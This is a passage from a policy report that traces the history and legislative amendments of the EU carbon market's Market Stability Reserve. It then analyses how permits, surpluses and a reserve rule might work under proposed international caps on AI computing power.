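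The table lists these changes along with two related ones, the early auctions for REPowerEU (the programme to replace Russian fuel) and the new rules for the ETS2 reserve. All followed the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a law and both Parliament and a qualified majority of governments must approve it.

| Adopted | Change | Occasion | Months since proposal | Effect on supply |
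|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Withdrawal rate of 24% until 2023, cancellation from 2023 | Rules for 2021–2030 | 32 | Tighter |
| February 2023 | Early auctions for REPowerEU | War in Ukraine | 9 | More now, less later |
| April 2023 | Rate of 24% until 2030 | Tougher 2030 climate target | 21 | Tighter |
| May 2023 | Smoother withdrawals, fixed cancellation level | Tougher 2030 climate target | 22 | Mixed |
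| October 2026 | Larger releases from the ETS2 reserve | Worry about fuel costs | 10 | Looser |
| November 2026 (Parliament's vote) | Cancellation level of 700 million | High energy prices | 8 | Looser |
| Pending since July 2026 | Lower rate, falling thresholds, corrected count | Rules for the 2030s | – | Slightly looser |

The three changes that responded to energy costs took 8 to 10 months. The others took 21 to 32.

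### Nine withdrawals without a vote

The nine yearly withdrawals from January 2019 to August 2027 add up to about 2.7 billion allowances, and none of them required negotiation or a vote by legislators. Backloading postponed a third as many allowances, but it took nineteen months and four votes in Parliament. At that pace, each yearly withdrawal would have come due before negotiators had agreed on the previous one.

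The reserve also changed which side needs a majority. In April 2013, supporters of backloading needed a majority to withhold allowances, and they lost by 334 votes to 315. Under the reserve, withdrawals happen unless opponents pass a law to stop them, so they would now continue if Parliament split the same way.

In September 2022, during the energy crisis, the reserve began withdrawing 348 million allowances. A government that wanted those allowances on the market had to persuade the Commission to propose a law, then win the support of Parliament and most other governments before the auctions took place.

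Governments also have a financial reason to tolerate withdrawals. If they auction 25% fewer allowances and the price rises by a third, they earn the same amount. The price has risen by far more than that since 2017, although the withdrawals explain only part of the rise.

### Tightening in 2018 and 2023

In July 2015, three months before legislators adopted the reserve, the Commission proposed the bill that would first change it. The bill set new rules for 2021–2030, and Parliament and the governments added the doubled withdrawal rate and cancellation to it during negotiations. The law took effect in April 2018, almost nine months before the first withdrawal, so legislators had decided that the 2015 version of the reserve was too weak before seeing it work.

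The doubled rate was due to end in 2023, so keeping it required another law. Parliament adopted its position in April 2022 by 490 votes to 127, with 7 abstentions. The aim was to protect against price falls from shocks such as the pandemic, according to the European Parliament's *"Fit for 55": Parliament wants to extend the Market Stability Reserve*. HowTheyVote.eu's *Revision of the Market Stability Reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System* records the final vote, in March 2023, as 504 to 118, with 11 abstentions. EU Monitor's *Decision (EU) 2023/852 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives 15 May as the date the decision entered into force.

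Without that decision, the rate would have fallen back to 12% in 2024. The withdrawals that began in September 2024 and September 2025 would then have totalled about 270 million allowances instead of 543 million, if the bank had been the same size. The 24% rate now expires in 2030, so legislators who want to keep it longer will have to negotiate again.

The second law of 2023 smoothed the withdrawal formula, removing its jump at 833 million allowances, and fixed the cancellation level at 400 million. Only a new law could remove the jump, so a complete ban on amendments would be a mistake.

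Legislators expected from the start to revisit the rules. The 2015 decision requires the Commission to monitor the reserve, review it and propose changes where appropriate. Legislators committed to the numbers only until a new law replaced them.

### Selling allowances for REPowerEU

In May 2022 the Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for REPowerEU by selling allowances from the reserve. At €80 each, that would have meant selling 250 million allowances. The TNAC was 1,449 million at the time, far above the level at which the reserve withdraws allowances. The reserve would therefore have been taking allowances out of auctions while the EU sold others from the reserve's stock. The sale would also have used the reserve to fund unrelated spending.

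Parliament and the governments dropped the idea in December 2022. They decided instead to raise 60% of the €20 billion from allowances set aside for the Innovation Fund, which pays for low-carbon technology, and 40% from allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned in 2027–2030. At the 2025 average price of €74, that is about 162 million allowances from the fund and 108 million from the later auctions.

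The compromise left the reserve's stock and formula unchanged but let companies buy more allowances during the crisis, regardless of the TNAC. A rule that protects the reserve does not stop legislators from changing supply through auction dates, free allocation or the cap.

The reserve then partly undid the early sales. Suppose governments sell one allowance in 2024 instead of 2029, and the buyer saves it. The TNAC for 2024 is one allowance higher, so the reserve withdraws an extra 0.24 allowances over the twelve months from September 2025. It has withdrawn only a third of that by December 2025, so the TNAC for 2025 is 0.92 higher. That TNAC is in the one-for-one range, so the reserve withdraws another 0.92 from September 2026.

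By August 2027 the reserve has withdrawn 1.16 allowances in response to one early sale, and the 2029 auction is still one allowance smaller. If withdrawals have stopped by 2029, selling early will have left companies with fewer allowances unless the reserve later releases them.

### Poland's challenge in court

Poland, which generated about four-fifths of its electricity from coal when legislators created the reserve, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the 2015 decision. The main dispute in the case, C-5/16, was over whether the decision required a unanimous vote. The EU treaty requires unanimity for environmental measures "significantly affecting" a country's choice of energy sources, and Poland argued that a higher carbon price would have that effect on a country that relied on coal.

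The Court rejected the whole challenge on 21 June 2018. It read the unanimity requirement narrowly, as an exception that applies only when a law's main purpose is to change a country's energy supply. The reserve's purpose was to correct a surplus in the carbon market, and any effect on Poland's power stations was indirect. A broader reading would have given every government a veto over much of EU climate policy, since almost any carbon price affects the choice between coal and gas.

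Poland also objected to the starting date. The Commission had proposed 2021, and in October 2014 the EU's heads of government endorsed a reserve in line with that proposal, but Parliament and the Council later chose 2019. The Court held that the leaders' conclusions did not prevent legislators from choosing an earlier date. The European Council, where the leaders meet, normally decides by consensus, so if its conclusions had bound legislators, Poland could have used its veto there to block changes it could not block in an ordinary vote.

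The Court also rejected Poland's argument that the decision violated legitimate expectations. It does not generally protect companies from changes that legislators have the power to make. The judgment therefore made the reserve harder to challenge but did not protect it from amendment. A steelmaker that invested because of the 400 million cancellation level would probably have little chance of defending that level in court.

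### The 2026 negotiations

The pressure to loosen the rules came from the heads of government. At their March summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised near-term changes, according to ESG Today's *EU Commission Launches First of Planned ETS Carbon Market Reforms*. About two weeks later, on 1 April, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. A single sentence ended the cancellation clause from the day the new law took effect.

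The Commission could have included the change in the wider review it was already preparing for July. In April it instead proposed a separate, faster law, arguing that waiting would allow more allowances to be cancelled. In the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026), Wopke Hoekstra, the climate commissioner, said the proposal delivered on one of the commitments EU leaders had made. The same statement says the reserve would keep its "rules-based design".

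The proposal left the thresholds and rate for the yearly withdrawals unchanged. Energy Connects reported that some traders had expected a more aggressive step. The Commission's concession would put no extra allowances on the market until the reserve started releasing them, possibly in the late 2030s.

In May, Parliament appointed a social democrat, Pierfrancesco Maran, to lead the negotiations and rejected a fast-track procedure, according to Carbon Pulse's *EU Parliament chooses lead negotiator for MSR adjustment, rejects fast-track procedure* (2026). Its environment committee then voted to keep cancellation but raise the level to 650 million. MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026) reported the result on 10 September. The ECR Group, whose negotiator opposed it, gives the vote as 43 to 21, with 6 abstentions.

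The remaining steps took about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 September | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 23 September | Governments' ambassadors agree theirs |
| 20 October | Negotiators agree to keep cancellation, above 700 million |
| 28 October | The Council promises in writing to accept Parliament's text |
| 4 November | The environment committee approves the text |
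| 24 November | Parliament approves it by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions |

In the final count, which Votemap compiled from Parliament's published data, 366 of the 403 votes in favour came from the centre-right European People's Party, the social democrats, the liberals and the Greens. None of their members voted against. The far-right Patriots for Europe cast most of the votes against, with 53. The ECR Group had condemned the committee's version in September, but 63 of its members abstained and only 6 voted against.

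The broad majority makes sense because those who wanted to protect the climate target kept cancellation, while those who worried about shortages got a larger reserve. Both sides could also expect another chance to change the number in the wider review.

The Council still has to adopt the text formally, and apparently had not done so by early December. Its written promise makes a rejection unlikely, but if it adopts the text too late, the allowances that the reserve took in during 2026 could still be cancelled in January under the old level.

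### Three bills at once

In July 2026, the Commission proposed changing the reserve's rules for the second time that year, before legislators had finished with its April proposal. Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System* describes the July proposal as complementing the April one. But the Commission designed the July package on the assumption that cancellation would end, and Parliament and the governments then decided to keep it. The wider review may lower the cancellation level again, so the 700 million level that Parliament approved in November may not last long.

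The July proposal goes further than the April one because it would change the thresholds, which legislators have not changed since 2015. It would also change the cap. According to ICAP, extending the current rules would end the supply of new allowances around 2039, while the proposal would continue it into the 2040s.

Parliament may rewrite much of this. On 7 December it announced that its environment committee had adopted a position by 54 votes to 31, with 2 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030*, 2026). The committee wants the cap to fall in four stages, rather than the two the Commission proposed: by 3.8% a year in 2031–2033, 3.7% in 2034–2035, 2.7% in 2036–2038 and 1.7% after that. The full Parliament is due to vote in December and must then reach an agreement with the governments.

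Legislators used a third bill to change the ETS2 reserve, which the same 2015 decision governs. Negotiators reached a deal in June, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*, and ministers approved it in October. The agreed text from the Council of the EU doubles the releases at high prices and keeps unreleased allowances valid after 2030. In both carbon markets, legislators therefore chose in 2026 to keep allowances that the earlier rules would have removed.

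### Does the rule survive high prices?

This history may show that the reserve moved bargaining from yearly volumes to the parameters of the formula. It may instead show that legislators respected the rule only while prices were tolerable, and that the rule began to weaken once allowances became expensive.

At first sight, the recent changes support the second interpretation. Legislators tightened the reserve in 2018, after a year in which the price averaged less than €6 and ended near €8. They loosened it in 2026, after the price reached €90. They also loosened the ETS2 price clause before that market opened.

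The dates in between fit less well, so the price of allowances alone is a poor guide to what legislators will do. Allowances cost €83 on average in 2023, more than in 2024 or 2025, yet Parliament voted 504 to 118 that year to keep the high withdrawal rate. In autumn 2026 the average was €86, well above the March low of €64, and Parliament and the governments still gave industry less than the Commission had proposed.

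Energy costs may be a better explanation, since both REPowerEU and the April proposal came during energy crises. Parliament also moved to the right in the 2024 election. There are too few decisions to separate these causes.

I think the first interpretation fits the record better so far. Legislators let the yearly withdrawals continue through two energy crises. In 2022 they refused to sell the reserve's stock, and in 2026 they changed a number that will matter mainly in the 2030s. The rule let them make a concession without immediately restoring the surplus.

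But nobody has yet tested the reserve in a severe shortage. It has only withdrawn allowances, and did so while companies held enough banked allowances to cover most of a year's emissions. If companies had almost no banked allowances left and the price were €200, the formula would still release at most 100 million allowances a year. Governments would then have a much stronger reason to add allowances outside the rule than they had in 2022 or 2026.

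### What doubt about the rule costs

When the European Parliament approved the reserve in 2015, Bruegel argued that the mechanism was unsuitable for producing a carbon price investors could rely on, and that its main value was as a signal of political support. If that is right, reopening the rule can do harm even when the new numbers are sensible, because companies learn that the numbers can change.

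In the ten-year example, with 90 million allowances banked, permanently cancelling 30 million raises the price from €6 to €15 if companies believe the cancellation is final. Suppose instead that the 30 million are in a reserve, and legislators will decide after year five whether to cancel them or return them in years nine and ten. Companies think the two outcomes are equally likely.

Call their yearly cut before the decision *a* million tonnes. After the decision they will have to cut 4 − *a* a year if the allowances return, or 10 − *a* if they do not. Without interest, today's price has to equal the average price that companies expect later, so

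*a = ½(4 − a) + ½(10 − a), which gives a = 3.5.*

| | Cut per year (million tonnes) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, before the decision | 3.5 | €10.50 |
| Years 6–10, if the allowances return | 0.5 | €1.50 |
| Years 6–10, if legislators cancel them | 6.5 | €19.50 |

Doubt about whether the allowances will stay off the market halves the effect of cancellation on the early price, from €9 to €4.50. It also makes the price jump by €9, up or down, when legislators decide. A company that wants to build a low-carbon plant in year three has to consider that the price may fall to €1.50, even if legislators intend to keep the allowances off the market.

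Legislators can also reduce doubt by amending the law. The reserve began to affect the allowance price in 2018, when a tougher law persuaded traders that the surplus would not last. In April 2026 the price rose after a proposal to loosen the reserve, because traders had feared worse. If everyone expects a weak rule to fail, leaving it unchanged is not necessarily more credible than amending it.

### Majority voting and vetoes

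The EU could make all these changes because no single country can block them. Passing them takes a qualified majority in the Council, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law normally takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. Poland alone could not stop the reserve in 2015 or the longer period of high withdrawals in 2023.

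Requiring unanimity would have made the reserve more stable after its adoption, since any government that liked the rule could have vetoed a weaker one. But legislators would probably never have adopted the reserve on those terms, and they could not easily have corrected its mistakes. The EU's procedure is less demanding than unanimity, but opponents still have to win over the Commission, Parliament and most governments to weaken the rule. In 2026 the Commission's support was not enough to end cancellation.

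Many international treaties are harder to correct. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the countries that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a treaty sets a figure like 833 million and the market later shrinks by half, a country that benefits from the old figure can keep it for itself by rejecting the amendment.

Parties can prepare for this by agreeing on a voting rule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries that vote. The result also binds the countries that voted against it.

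## Deciding what a permit and a surplus would be under a compute cap

An international limit on AI computing power would probably need a rule that lets countries change it by vote, like the Montreal Protocol's, since any figure in the treaty could be wrong within a few years. But negotiators would first have to decide what to count. An EU allowance always covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, while a compute permit could cover a chip or a year of use. That choice determines whether unused permits can build up as EU allowances did.

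### What the proposals would limit

The simplest proposals set a ceiling on the size of each training run, the process that produces an AI model from data. Size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would ban the development of AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify ceilings, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs are already approaching 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

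Some of these proposals add other restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would ban large amounts of further training on existing models and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. A ceiling on the size of each training run needs no permits, because every company may train up to the limit as often as it likes.

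Other proposals limit a total and divide it into permits. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and colleagues recommend Plan A, under which countries cap the number of robots and the amount of computing hardware they produce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's permit rule, under which the state auctions permits to build robots or compute, companies trade them freely, and the auction revenue pays for a dividend to every citizen.

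The cap in Plan A is generous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the limit as fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States could have 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. Demand would still exceed supply, and a robot permit would cost about $200,000. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary of the same plan, gives the limit as one doubling a year. Over three years, fourfold annual growth compounds to 64-fold, while annual doubling compounds to only eightfold.

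Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference, the running of trained models for users. They leave training alone because they fear that a limit would harm research. Each large company would receive free yearly allowances, measured in megawatts of power:

*allowances = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × assistance factor.*

The assistance factor lets the regulator favour companies that use clean energy or penalise those that broke the rules. A company that uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark gets more allowances than it needs, and may sell the surplus or save it for later years. Bornstein and Bedi set no limit on saving and no procedure for removing a surplus.

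Despite the proposal's name, this formula does not fix a total. If every company doubles its computing, the regulator hands out twice as many allowances, so the system limits power per FLOP more than it limits FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi's proof that companies would compute less also depends on allowances having a price. In their model, a company chooses an amount of computing

*x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1)),*

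where *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the allowance price and *k* describes how performance improves with more computing. A higher allowance price reduces *x*. But if a surplus pushes *b* to zero, *x* is the same as without any cap.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute used in "high-stakes" training runs in each period. Governments would auction permits, companies could trade them, and random audits with rising penalties would enforce the limit. A risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluators, would require a developer with weak safeguards to hold more permits for the same run. Christoph mentions that early carbon markets issued too many permits, but does not say whether companies could save compute permits or what regulators should do with a surplus.

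The multiplier also makes the physical limit flexible. Permits for 100 units cover 100 units of computing at a multiplier of 1, but 200 units at a multiplier of 0.5. If every developer improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier from 1 to 0.5, total computing could double under the same cap.

| Proposal | What it limits | How companies get permits | What could build up unused |
|---|---|---|---|
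| Miotti and Wasil | Size of each AI development project | No permits | Nothing |
| Plan A | Chips and robots built | Auction | Chips, and permits if companies may keep them |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running models each year | Free, by formula | Saved allowances |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted compute for high-stakes training runs | Auction | Permits, if companies may keep them |

### Where a surplus could build up

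Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, a company that trains a model with 10²³ FLOP does not gain the right to a larger run next year. It has no surplus to save or sell, so a reserve like the EU's would have nothing to withdraw. The ceiling can still stop binding, for example if smaller runs become good enough. The only remedy is to change the ceiling, and Miotti and Wasil provide for this with a yearly conference and an agency that may adjust it.

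Permits to build chips work differently because a company uses the permit once but the chip runs for years. Suppose the government sells 100 permits a year, one for each chip, and each chip lasts five years, so there are 500 chips in total. If demand for AI falls and the government halves the next year's permits, the total falls only 10%, to 450. A rule that adjusts new permits would therefore take years to remove a surplus of chips.

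It would act much faster in a market that grows as quickly as Plan A allows. If companies build 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 chips over five years, most of the 341 chips come from the last year. Halving that year's permits would reduce the total by 38%, to 213.

An idle chip is only partly like a banked allowance. Its owner can't save the hours it spends switched off but can switch it on at any time, and thousands of idle chips together could carry out a large training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI while their computing power keeps growing. The more compute a country has, the sooner a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

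Yearly permits to use compute come closest to carbon allowances. Bornstein and Bedi measure their allowances in megawatts, a rate of power use, so a one-megawatt allowance presumably covers 8,760 megawatt-hours over the year. A company that uses 6,000 could save the other 2,760 for later. A regulator could add up the unused megawatt-hours that companies have saved and get a figure much like the EU's total number of allowances in circulation.

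But a saved compute permit becomes more powerful with age, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether a company emits it in 2026 or 2028. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that keeps a one-FLOP permit for two years can use it to do what would have taken nine such permits when it was issued. Companies could also pool several years of permits for a single very large training run. A large bank of saved permits would therefore be a safety concern even if permits remained expensive.

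### Scarce permits do not guarantee weaker AI

In the EU, a binding cap gives permits a scarcity price and holds down emissions, which are what the EU wants to limit. Under a compute cap, however, permits can be scarce while AI models keep improving, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

The draft in *An International Agreement* limits compute only as a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

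Researchers combine the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms in a measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

*effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.*

The efficiency gain is the compute an old method needs divided by the compute a new method needs for the same result. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is 3. The table shows a cap of 100 units when efficiency triples every year.

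| Year | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap that would keep effective compute at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 33 |
| 2 | 900 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 4 |

Better algorithms do not necessarily leave permits unused. Suppose customers want 100 tasks from AI models, each task takes one unit of compute, and there are 100 permits, each covering one unit. Efficiency then triples, so a task takes a third of a unit and costs less. If customers want 200 tasks at the lower price, companies need only 67 permits and the other 33 are surplus. If customers want 600 tasks, companies would need 200 permits, so the permit price rises and the cap limits them to 300 tasks.

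Recent spending suggests the second case is more likely for now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, even though algorithms were improving throughout. A regulator who counted unused permits would see a tight market while the capability the cap was meant to limit kept rising.

### How quickly algorithms improve

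Most estimates put the efficiency gain at around threefold a year, but they measure different things. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), tracks how much training compute language models need to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result as 2.83-fold a year, so the compute required halves every eight months.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the gain for inference using the falling price of getting a given benchmark score from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the gain from better algorithms is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both results alongside a 2025 guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

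*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works from the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. It assumes that

*growth in task length = sensitivity to compute × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency),*

with all growth rates in logarithms. Since the other three quantities can be estimated from data, the equation gives the growth in efficiency, about 3.5-fold a year. This has the advantage of including post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. But the estimate of sensitivity comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

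*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest training run that has reached that level so far. A weighted average across levels gives a 60-fold gain a year.

| Estimate | What becomes more efficient | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
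| Ho and colleagues | Training language models | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models | 3-fold | 25 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Completing longer tasks | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| MIRI | Matching an existing model | 60-fold | 7 months |

One commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low, because the threefold figure leaves out post-training and distillation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model needs little compute of its own, although someone has to train the large one first. A new cap would not prevent distillation, because large models already exist.

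These estimates imply very different delays under a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and today's best models take 10²⁷, developers need a thousandfold efficiency gain to match them legally. That takes a little over six years at threefold a year, but only 20 months at 60-fold.

A cap would probably change the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured gains, because some methods improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls these methods scale-dependent. If most progress comes from such methods, a cap would slow it considerably, and extrapolating the past rate would overstate how quickly the cap stops binding.

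Scarcity also gives developers a stronger reason to look for ways to use less compute. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers, notably DeepSeek, towards more efficient methods. Both effects could occur at once, with more researchers working on efficiency but less compute for testing their ideas. The estimates in the table all come from periods without a global cap, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

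#### More compute at the time of use

Developers can also improve results after training by using more compute on each question, letting a model reason for longer or try many times. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and someone can check the answers, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one correct solution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these methods as a source of progress separate from larger training runs, whose compute has grown about fivefold a year.

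A ceiling on training leaves this source open. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), for instance, would let companies keep running existing models. Bornstein and Bedi's cap restricts inference but not training. They estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer users, about as much as one of the largest training runs. A limit on chips covers both training and inference without having to tell them apart.

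### How a compute cap could go slack

A count of unused permits would reveal some causes of slack and miss others.

| Cause | Would it leave permits unused? |
|---|---|
| Inflated baselines | Yes, from the first year |
| A fall in investment | Yes, once demand drops below supply |
| Better algorithms | Only if demand for AI grows more slowly than efficiency |
| Undeclared chips | Only if the people using them also hold permits |
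| New members with generous quotas | Yes, once they join |

Governments often base free permits on past use, a method called grandfathering. A company that expects a cap then has a reason to inflate its baseline by running its computers harder beforehand. If each company receives permits for 90% of its past use, one that raises its use from 100 units to 150 gets 135 permits. When it returns to 100 units, it has 35 permits left over.

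Countries have the same incentive. The LessWrong review of Plan A predicts that national limits on robots will be the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators could settle this dispute by giving both sides the larger limit, which would create a surplus within the first year.

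According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A cap that allows for growth this fast can quickly stop binding if investment falls. Suppose companies use 100 units of compute this year, and the government issues enough permits for use to quadruple each year, which means 400 next year and 1,600 the year after. If use only doubles each year, companies need 600 permits over those two years and have 1,400 left, enough for three and a half years at the new level of use. By comparison, the EU took about four years to build up a surplus worth one year of emissions.

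Bornstein and Bedi's formula would limit this problem because allowances follow use. They cite the EU's practice of averaging a company's output over two years. If a company's use fell from 100 to 60 and stayed there, it would receive 100 allowances in the first year, 80 in the second and 60 after that. Its surplus would reach 60 allowances and then stop growing. But the formula would also give the company more allowances when its use grew, so it would do little to keep total computing down.

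**Undeclared chips.** Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud providers already record and bill its use by the hour, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip meters are not yet good enough for enforcement. Billing works when the customer and the provider both want an accurate bill, and a government checking a rival cannot rely on that shared interest. *The Closing Window* proposes instead tracking chips from the factory and allowing only monitored data centres to receive them.

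Hidden computing affects the number of unused permits differently depending on who does it. Suppose all 100 permits are in use, and a company that holds some of them moves 30 units of work to smuggled chips. It now has 30 spare permits, which look like weak demand. If the regulator withdraws them, declared use is limited to 70 and total use stays at 100, so the cap holds even though the regulator has misread the cause. If instead a secret project that never held permits runs 30 units of work, total use rises to 130, but declared use stays at 100 and the number of unused permits does not change.

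How much computing people could hide is uncertain. The forum summary of Plan A reports that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Ordinary devices are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Plan A acknowledges the risk that this share would shrink if economic growth multiplied the number of devices.

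A country may demand a generous quota as a condition of joining a compute cap. If it uses 10 units of compute and receives permits for 40, it can sell 30 to companies elsewhere, adding to supply much as international credits did in the EU. Quotas based on population would create the largest surpluses in populous countries with few data centres. Membership would also bring the 10 units the country already uses under the cap. Negotiators can calculate the surplus before the country joins, and could limit how many permits it may sell until its own use catches up.

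## Drafting and testing a reserve rule for a compute cap

Yearly permits to use compute resemble carbon allowances more closely than any other permits governments could create, so they give the EU's rule its best chance of working for AI. The rule, numbers and cases below are this report's own analysis, not a published proposal. The example leaves out prices and assumes how much compute companies use.

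### The EU's formula applied to compute

Suppose a treaty body issues 100 permits a year, each for one unit of compute, and companies use 100 a year and hold a bank of another 100 saved from earlier years. The reserve withholds permits from auction when the bank is above 45 and releases 5 when the bank is below 22. As shares of yearly use, these figures are close to the EU's as shares of its 2012 emissions. Each withdrawal is 24% of the bank or the excess over 45, whichever is smaller. At the end of every year, the body cancels whatever the reserve holds above 22.

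| Year | Bank at start | Withheld | Sold | Used | Bank at end | Cancelled | Left in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 24 | 76 | 100 | 76 | 2 | 22 |
| 2 | 76 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 100 | 57.8 | 18.2 | 22 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 100 | 45 | 12.8 | 22 |

The bank falls to 45 in three years. Cancellation permanently removes 33 of the 55 withheld permits, and the other 22 can return to the market. Without cancellation, all 55 could return, at 5 a year for eleven years.

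Companies use 100 units a year throughout, so the withdrawals affect computing only once demand grows. Suppose they want 110 units the next year, 120 the year after, and so on. With the original bank of 100, they could use all they wanted for four years. With a bank of 45, they run short in the third year, when they want 130 units and have 120 permits, including 5 released from the reserve. The rule therefore makes the cap bind two years earlier.

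Demand for compute can grow much faster than this. If it grew as quickly as OpenAI's compute spending has, companies would want 300 units in the first year and would use every permit they could get. The reserve would have withheld only 24, so companies would use 176 units instead of 200. A 24% rate suits a surplus that lasts for years, as the EU's did, but it is slow for one that companies could use up in months.

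### Five events and three readings of the bank

Now suppose the bank starts at 45, the reserve holds 22, and one of five things happens. The last column includes hidden use.

| Event during the year | Declared use | Bank at end | Permits sold next year | Effective compute this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles, use stays the same | 100 | 45 | 100 | 200 |
| Efficiency doubles, demand rises | 125 | 20 | 105 | 250 |
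| Investment in AI falls | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| Companies save permits for an expected cut in the cap | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| One country hides 10 units of use | 90 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

If algorithms become twice as efficient and use stays at 100, effective compute doubles, but the bank of unused allowances does not change, so the reserve does not adjust supply.

If the better algorithms also attract more customers, the rule makes matters worse. Companies draw on their saved permits, the bank falls below 22, and the reserve releases 5 more permits just as AI is becoming more capable. The releases are small, and cancellation limits them to 22 permits in total, but each permit allows more AI work than it did when the reserve withheld it. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled three times, 5 permits allow as much work as 40 did before.

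Of the five events, the EU designed its reserve only for the fall in investment. As in the carbon example, companies that save permits for an expected cut produce the same bank as a fall in investment does, so the reserve withholds 10 permits in that case too. If they keep their use at 90 the following year, the bank is still 55 and the reserve withholds another 10, so they give up 10 units of compute every year but hold only 10 extra permits.

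In a carbon market this is a flaw, but a compute regulator might want it because it discourages companies from saving permits for one very large training run. However, it does not prevent governments from hoarding chips. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute beforehand and keep it outside the monitored system, where it would not appear in a count of permits.

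The country that hides its use gains at the others' expense. Suppose it receives a fifth of the permits, uses 20 units and declares 10. Its false report raises the bank to 55, so the treaty body withholds 10 permits, 2 from this country and 8 from the rest. The country receives 18 permits and needs only 10 to cover its declared use, so it can sell the other 8 to companies in the countries that lost 8. Total computing stays at 100, but honest users have to buy the permits that were withheld from them. The body withholds another 10 permits each year the false reports continue.

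### Which permits the body could withhold

The reserve needs auctions to take permits from. Bornstein and Bedi would give every permit away, because they expect companies to move abroad if charged for permits, which they call "AI leakage". This is less of a worry under a treaty that covers every country with a large AI industry, since companies would have fewer places to go.

A regulator could still cut supply by 24% by lowering the assistance factor in the formula to 0.76 for every company. But this would invite disputes over individual companies' permits, which the EU avoids by auctioning fewer permits instead.

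National quotas create the same problem. If each government gives its quota to its own companies for free, the treaty body has nothing to withhold. It could keep some permits to auction itself, but it could then withhold only those permits each year. If it auctioned only 10 of the 100 permits each year, it would need six years instead of three to reduce the bank from 100 to 45.

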